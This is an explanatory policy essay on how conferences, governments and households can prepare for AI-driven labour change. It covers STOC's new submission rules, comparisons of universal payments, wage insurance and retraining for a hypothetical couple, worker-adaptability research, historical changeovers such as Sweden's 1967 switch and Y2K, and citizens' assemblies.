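The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is a small institution that has already had to rewrite its rules partway through the change. A committee of 99 researchers chooses which papers to present. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* observes that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem. The committee feared that it would receive more papers than it could discuss, and that speakers would be unable to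 answer questions about their own results. Submissions to a machine learning conference had just tripled in a year to 60,000.

For its 2027 meeting, STOC limited each author to five papers and made authors' names and submissions public. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors who need an exception can ask the chair.

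The video is a clever requirement because it tests whether authors understand their proofs, and a correct proof is no longer good evidence of that. But the conference seems unsure how much the video should count. The explanation of the rules says the paper is the main thing being evaluated, while STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. That could hurt a brilliant mathematician who is nervous on camera.

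STOC had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. Its public list has 1,665. Watching every video once would take about 555 to 830 hours, or six to eight hours for each committee member, though reviewers don't have to watch them. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the limit of five per author.

The committee calls the conference's rules experiments and plans to keep the ones that work. It may have trouble telling which those are because it changed all the rules at once, a problem Popper saw in sweeping reforms. It could learn more next year by dropping one rule and keeping the others.

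FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-written text in papers for 2026, then decided to allow it for 2027 if authors disclose it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). Conferences can correct themselves this quickly because they start afresh every year, and authors who dislike the rules can submit elsewhere. People who depend on a benefits office have no such alternative, so its mistakes are more serious and it needs a deliberate way to find them.

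## Preparing workers and the public

A family with a mortgage can't change its plans every year. In one hypothetical couple, Anna is 52 and earns $50,000 a year processing insurance claims, and Ben earns $30,000 cleaning a hospital. If Anna loses her job because her employer starts using AI for claims, they will need to replace her income while she looks for work, and there has to be a job she can get. If they were warned in advance, they might save more or put off moving house. They may also want a say in how the country uses AI.

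Most proposals concentrate on the couple's income, and people disagree about whether the money should go to everyone or only to workers like Anna.

### Kinder's case against paying everyone

Kinder argues that government support during the transition has to go to people who have lost their jobs, rather than to everyone. In the 2020 pandemic, office workers could stay safely at home, while nurses, grocery clerks and cleaners had to go in because nobody could manage without them. AI threatens the office jobs first, so society will still depend on people who work in person. Kinder asks why anyone would clean hospital floors or care for the elderly if the government sent everyone a cheque big enough to replace a software engineer's salary. A smaller cheque wouldn't replace that salary, and she thinks it would leave people just as angry. Her objection no longer applies once robots can do the in-person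 work, so universal payments could still suit the end state.

Large universal payments would also be too expensive for today's economy. Paying $100,000 a year to each of roughly 265 million American adults would cost $26.5 trillion, about four-fifths of everything the country now produces. The government would run out of money well before the payments caused a shortage of hospital cleaners. An economy in which machines did nearly all the work might be large enough to afford them.

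Kinder's argument is much weaker against small payments. If every adult received $12,000 a year, Ben would keep the money whether he worked or not, so an hour of cleaning would still earn him as much as before, apart from any extra tax. In an American experiment led by the economist Eva Vivalt, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others received $50 a month. In the first results, from 2024, those on the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others, a reduction a hospital could cope with. But the recipients knew the money would stop, and there were too few of them to affect local wages, so a permanent payment to everyone might reduce work by more.

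A small payment also does more good than Kinder allows. The laid-off engineer who drives for Uber told her he would need about $50,000 a year in most of America, or $70,000 in the San Francisco area, to feel he wasn't falling through the cracks. His unemployment benefit had run out after six months, and he was skipping a medical procedure because of the cost. An extra $12,000 wouldn't restore his old salary of about $200,000, but it would raise a $38,000 income to the $50,000 he named.

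Hospitals could also respond to a larger payment by raising wages. Kinder expects enormous wage inflation in essential jobs. If the hospital had to pay Ben $45,000 to stay, he would receive some of the gains from AI through his wages. But patients and taxpayers would bear the cost. As care became more expensive, each cheque would buy less of it, so voters might demand bigger cheques. Higher wages weaken Kinder's objection only if enough people go on doing the work.

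### One household, three kinds of support

Suppose Anna loses her job, searches for six months and then finds one that pays $40,000. Over two years the couple earn $120,000 instead of the $160,000 they expected. Leaving aside taxes and existing benefits, a government could help them in three ways:

- A targeted benefit pays 60 per cent of Anna's old wage while she is out of work, for up to a year.
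- *Wage insurance* pays half the difference between her old wage and her new one, for up to two years after she starts the new job.
- A universal payment gives every adult $12,000 a year.

| Scheme | Support if Anna works again after six months | Couple's income over two years | Support if she finds no work | Couple's income over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted benefit | $15,000 | $135,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
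| Wage insurance | $7,500 | $127,500 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Universal payment | $48,000 | $168,000 | $48,000 | $108,000 |

The universal payment would leave the couple with more than if Anna had kept her job, at least before the government raised taxes to fund it. It would pay the same to a couple who had lost nothing, and would cost about $3.2 trillion a year across the United States. Wage insurance would cost the least, but it would pay Anna nothing if she couldn't find a job.

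The schemes also affect how much Anna gains by accepting the $40,000 job. During the first year of the targeted benefit, she would give up $30,000 a year in support to take it, so she would be only $10,000 a year better off. With wage insurance, she would be $45,000 better off. A government could combine the two by paying a benefit for the first few months and wage insurance afterwards.

Targeting requires somebody to decide who qualifies. From 1962 to 2022, the American government's Trade Adjustment Assistance programme helped people who lost their jobs because of imports. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) reports that the programme's investigators needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of technology. Proving that AI caused a layoff would probably be at least as hard. Kinder's law firm stops hiring juniors, so there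 would be no layoff to investigate. A scheme that covered every lost job, whatever the cause, would avoid the investigation but still not help the juniors who were never hired.

### Evidence on wage insurance and retraining

The trade programme offered most workers retraining and longer unemployment benefits. Workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead. Hyman and colleagues followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared those who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with those who lost them just before. Other benefits, notably disability insurance, also become easier to get at 50. To allow for this, the researchers made the same comparison among workers whose firms had applied to the programme and been turned down.

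People eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be in work during the next two years, though the difference disappeared after four. Over those four years they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than similar workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630. This was mainly because they found work about three months sooner, and there was no sign that they had settled for lower wages. The government got back more in taxes and unused unemployment benefits than it paid out. If Anna also found her new job three months sooner, she would earn an extra $10,000 over the two years, more than the $8,750 she would receive in subsidy.

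These results may not carry over to a large AI transition. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of people claiming unemployment benefits were eligible, so they hardly competed with one another for jobs. If millions had wage insurance, some would find work sooner only by taking jobs that would otherwise have gone to others, and employers might cut wages because the government would make up half the difference between a worker's old and new pay.

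The scheme also gave professionals very little. It paid at most $10,000 over two years, and nothing to anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000. The former USAID official whom Kinder met would have received nothing for taking an $80,000 teaching job, even though her pay would have fallen by about $120,000. Raising the limits would help her, but would also give more public money to people who had been well paid.

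Small eligibility rules can affect how many people a scheme helps. A Canadian trial covered 75 per cent of the drop in earnings, but people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many couldn't. Germany required workers to apply before they started a new job, and few took part.

The evidence for retraining is better than Kinder suggests when she calls it one of the worst-performing labour policies. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, made use of the fact that the trade programme assigned firms to investigators largely by chance, and some investigators approved more cases than others. Approved workers, who could get both retraining and longer benefits, earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though by the end they no longer earned more per year. Using data from Virginia, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, found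 that retraining and wage insurance may have similar long-run effects on jobs and earnings.

Some training programmes do much better by preparing people for particular jobs in industries that are hiring. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz et al., 2022) reviewed randomised trials of these programmes and found that earnings were 14 to 39 per cent higher in the year after training. Most participants had started on low incomes, and the programmes selected applicants who seemed likely to finish, so other workers, such as laid-off lawyers, might not see the same gain.

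AI also makes it harder to know which industries will be hiring. Kinder compares retraining to musical chairs, because jobs with similar pay may be disappearing while people train for them. She doesn't think the skilled trades can absorb everyone. There aren't enough trainers to teach large numbers of former consultants to be plumbers, and training that many would lower plumbers' pay, which is good partly because few people are qualified.

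Age makes retraining riskier too. If Anna gave up a $40,000 job for a two-year course that raised her later pay by $8,000 a year, she would need ten years to recover the $80,000 in lost wages. She would be 64 by then, and the higher pay would have to last all ten years.

### Who could cope with losing a job

Measures of AI exposure estimate how many of a job's tasks AI could help with or do, but not how badly a worker would suffer if the job went. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to measure that harm for 356 occupations that cover 95.9 per cent of the workforce. Their index gives equal weight to workers' savings, how well their skills match other jobs (especially growing ones), how many jobs there are where they live, and how few workers are 55 or older. A score of 75 means that the average person in an occupation is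 better placed than 75 per cent of American workers.

*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) scores occupations on an index of workers' capacity to adapt to job loss. Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the middle of the index. Marketing managers, for example, score 100. Another 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter, including 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, who score 14. About 86 per cent of these 6.1 million are women. College towns and state capitals have the highest shares of these vulnerable workers because universities and governments employ so many clerks.

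Insurance claims clerks like Anna score 30, which puts them just outside the vulnerable group. But an occupation's average is a poor guide to how well one person would cope. If Anna had no savings and lived in a small town, she might cope worse than many secretaries.

Kinder worries more about well-paid professionals, most of whom are in the group that Manning and Aguirre consider best prepared. These views are compatible, because a professional can have more savings and also more income to lose. Manning and Aguirre cite one study which found that graduates lost 20 per cent of their wages after losing a job, compared with 3 per cent for people who had dropped out of high school, although Swedish research found that more educated workers lost less. Their index also relies on evidence from past job losses, which happened while most other occupations were still hiring. If AI replaced the same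 skill everywhere, someone who could previously have used it in twenty different jobs could no longer move to any of them. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge this, and they don't try to predict who will lose a job.

### Call centres and mathematics departments

Call centres are one of the clearest places to look for early job losses, because chatbots can already answer many routine enquiries. Worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). It had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after growing in every earlier quarter since 2009.

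Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, also studied where people went after leaving call centres in middle-income countries. Half of those who changed jobs moved into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Although office work as a whole was still growing in these countries, only 10.8 per cent moved into fields such as technical support or software, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 per cent.

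In middle-income countries, call centre employment followed other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then fell behind. AI may be the cause, but other things changed in the same years. For example, companies may have hired too many people during the pandemic. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) considers this explanation for American office work but finds the decline rather long for a simple correction.

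In the Philippines, a centre of the industry, AI doesn't appear to be simply replacing workers. The country's outsourcing firms, which include more than call centres, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and were still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). AI may also be moving some jobs from rich countries to poorer ones. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that easier translation makes it easier to trade labour across borders.

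AI could reduce employment without replacing anyone completely. In an experiment with about 5,000 call centre workers, AI suggestions helped them resolve 14 per cent more enquiries an hour, and less skilled staff gained most. A company with the same number of enquiries could handle them with about 12 per cent fewer people. If lower prices attracted enough new customers, the company could hire more people instead.

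The causes of weak entry-level hiring are just as hard to separate. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes research on four countries which found that remote work explained the fall in hiring better than AI did, perhaps because juniors are harder to train remotely. But the jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can help with.

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, and 9 per cent more likely. Of those surveyed, 76.3 per cent expected AI to make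 a permanent academic post harder to get.

These were expectations, and few respondents had acted on them. Although 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8 per cent had decided to, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026). The respondents had also chosen to take part, and people who were already worried may have been more likely to do so, because the survey was connected to a letter about the problems AI was causing. It began as a departmental questionnaire for that letter, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

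Opinion may have shifted quickly, or the two groups may have differed. Many of the more than 20 mathematicians a reporter spoke to in Philadelphia that summer were optimistic about their own work, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Revelio's figures measure job losses but can't show what caused them, and most of the mathematicians who named AI as a reason to leave hadn't left. A university could learn more by following the same students for several years and recording when they leave, what they do next and whether their funding had run out.

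### Changing over on a fixed date

Governments have sometimes prepared whole populations very well for a change. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967. Parliament had approved the switch four years earlier, and a commission used that time to change road signs, rebuild junctions and replace or adapt buses. It advertised the date on milk cartons and held a song contest. That night, police kept most private traffic off the roads, and the few drivers still out stopped, moved to the right and waited until 5 a.m.

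Sweden reported 125 traffic accidents the next day, a Monday, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays, and none was fatal. Insurance claims fell by about 40 per cent but returned to normal within six weeks, presumably because drivers stopped being so careful. Sweden also had the advantage that its neighbours by land already drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left.

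Britain's currency change on 15 February 1971 was more gradual. The pound kept its value but was now divided into 100 pence instead of 240. The government announced the plan in 1966 and set up a Decimal Currency Board to run it. From 1968 people could get used to new 5p and 10p coins, which matched the size and value of the old shilling and two-shilling coins. Every household received a guide, and the banks closed for four days to convert their accounts. Shops could use either kind of money at first, but most switched so quickly that this period ended in August, about a year earlier than planned. Although the changeover went smoothly, many shoppers suspected shops of rounding prices up.

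The year 2000 computer problem had a fixed deadline but a less obvious solution. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Organisations had to find every affected system, repair or replace it, and set the clocks forward to test the repairs. They spent hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide, and there were few serious failures. In one, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from Down's syndrome screening.

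Some people took the quiet new year as proof that the danger had been exaggerated, especially since countries that spent much less also had little trouble. Others thought the repairs had worked, and that the countries that spent less had relied less on old computers or benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Both groups may be partly right. Successful preparation can look like a waste of money, which gives politicians little reason to pay for it.

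A fixed date helped because people had to change together. A Swede who started driving on the right a day early could have caused a crash. Because the planners knew the end state, they could print the new rules, practise them and tell when they had finished. Nobody can tell Anna when, or whether, AI will take over her job processing claims, or what occupation she should prepare for instead.

Parts of the method would still work. People could practise with decimal money while the old coins were still in use, and employers could similarly let staff use AI on real work before reorganising. Governments could also run tests like those used to prepare computers for the year 2000. When millions of Americans lost their jobs in the spring of 2020, several states' unemployment systems broke down under the number of claims. A state could test its system with a simulated month of five times the usual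 claims and repair whatever fails, without knowing whether AI or something else will cause the next surge.

### What the public expects

Sweden's switch to driving on the right went well even though 83 per cent of voters had rejected it in a 1955 referendum. A government could ignore the public on AI too, but people may dispute the effects of AI for decades, whereas Swedes could see within weeks that the roads were safe.

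Attitudes to AI vary greatly between countries. Steele and Cruz cite a 2025 survey of 47 countries in which 74 per cent of Nigerian and 69 per cent of Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans and 30 per cent of Australians. They also found that people tend to be less optimistic in countries where senior professionals earn more. This may be because those professionals have more to lose, but the pattern could have other causes.

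The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed. Both figures may be out of date. More than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

People who worry more about how AI will affect them don't always worry more about how it will affect society. *What is Work For?* (2026), which draws on a survey of 6,224 people, finds that Indians who use AI at work are more likely than other Indian workers to think it threatens their own jobs, but less worried about its effects on society. A single question about whether AI is good or bad would not reveal this difference.

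A *citizens' assembly* or jury brings together a small group of people, chosen to resemble the population, and gives them time to question experts before they decide, whereas polls usually ask for a quick answer. In 2019, two English juries with a total of 36 members spent five days considering whether accuracy or explanations mattered more when an AI system couldn't provide both. They generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight for choosing job applicants and dealing with offenders. An ordinary poll could easily have missed that distinction, which would be useful to someone drafting rules for hiring systems. But 36 people are too few to represent a country, and the organisers chose the examples and the experts.

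Governments don't have to follow a citizens' assembly's advice. In 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 randomly chosen residents met over three weekends to discuss what Europe should do about AI, but their recommendations were only advisory. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more influence, because parliament considered its proposals and then held a referendum, in which voters changed the constitution in 2018. Ministers could give an assembly on AI a specific decision, such as how much of a benefits office's work people should still do, and promise beforehand to accept its answer or explain publicly why not. Otherwise, people may reasonably conclude that officials only wanted to appear to listen.

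### Advice that goes out of date

One objection to preparing the public early is that the advice may be wrong. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon be better at the job. Ten years later, hospitals still need them. Anyone who followed his advice would have given up a well-paid career, and a hospital that followed it would be even shorter of staff.

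Reassurance can also be wrong. In February 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer, who believed that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no AI produce a genuinely new idea. The computer scientist who writes the blog didn't disagree, but warned that this could change quickly. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem mathematicians had worked on for 167 years. DeepTech reports that a month earlier another leading mathematician, Terence Tao, had expected people and AI to solve it in about 2050.

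Advisers disagree even about which jobs are exposed to AI today. Steele and Cruz compared several measures of exposure and found large differences. When they averaged five of them, health care jobs offered the best combination of high pay and low exposure. Averaging protects a student from a mistake in one method, but the methods may all share a mistake. Their own measure, for example, relies on how people used Claude and ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, when the best systems could do much less than they can now.

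The skilled trades are a popular alternative, but they take years to learn. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, predicts that two-legged robots will be doing useful work alongside tradespeople by April 2028, before someone starting a four-year apprenticeship today would finish. Such help falls far short of replacing a plumber and might even make an apprentice more productive, but the prediction gives apprentices a reason to learn to work with these robots.

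Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also argues that societies that dismiss AI's progress will only be able to react to it. SCSP, an American think tank, likewise warns in its *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) that "waiting for a perfect picture is itself a choice". That is true, but it doesn't justify every early warning. Alarm can itself do harm, for instance if good students abandon mathematics or radiology and the predicted losses never come. The mathematicians' survey suggests this could happen quickly. Some respondents had also stopped sharing unfinished work for fear that a colleague with an AI model would solve the problem first.

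The harm from a mistaken forecast depends on what people are advised to do. If an official tells a worker to save $5,000 and AI never affects her job, she still has the money. But a student who leaves a doctorate because of a forecast may be unable to return if it proves wrong. Career advisers could therefore encourage savings and broadly useful skills now, but require much stronger evidence before telling anyone to give up a profession. They could also put a date on their advice and say what would change it, such as two years of falling recruitment in a field.
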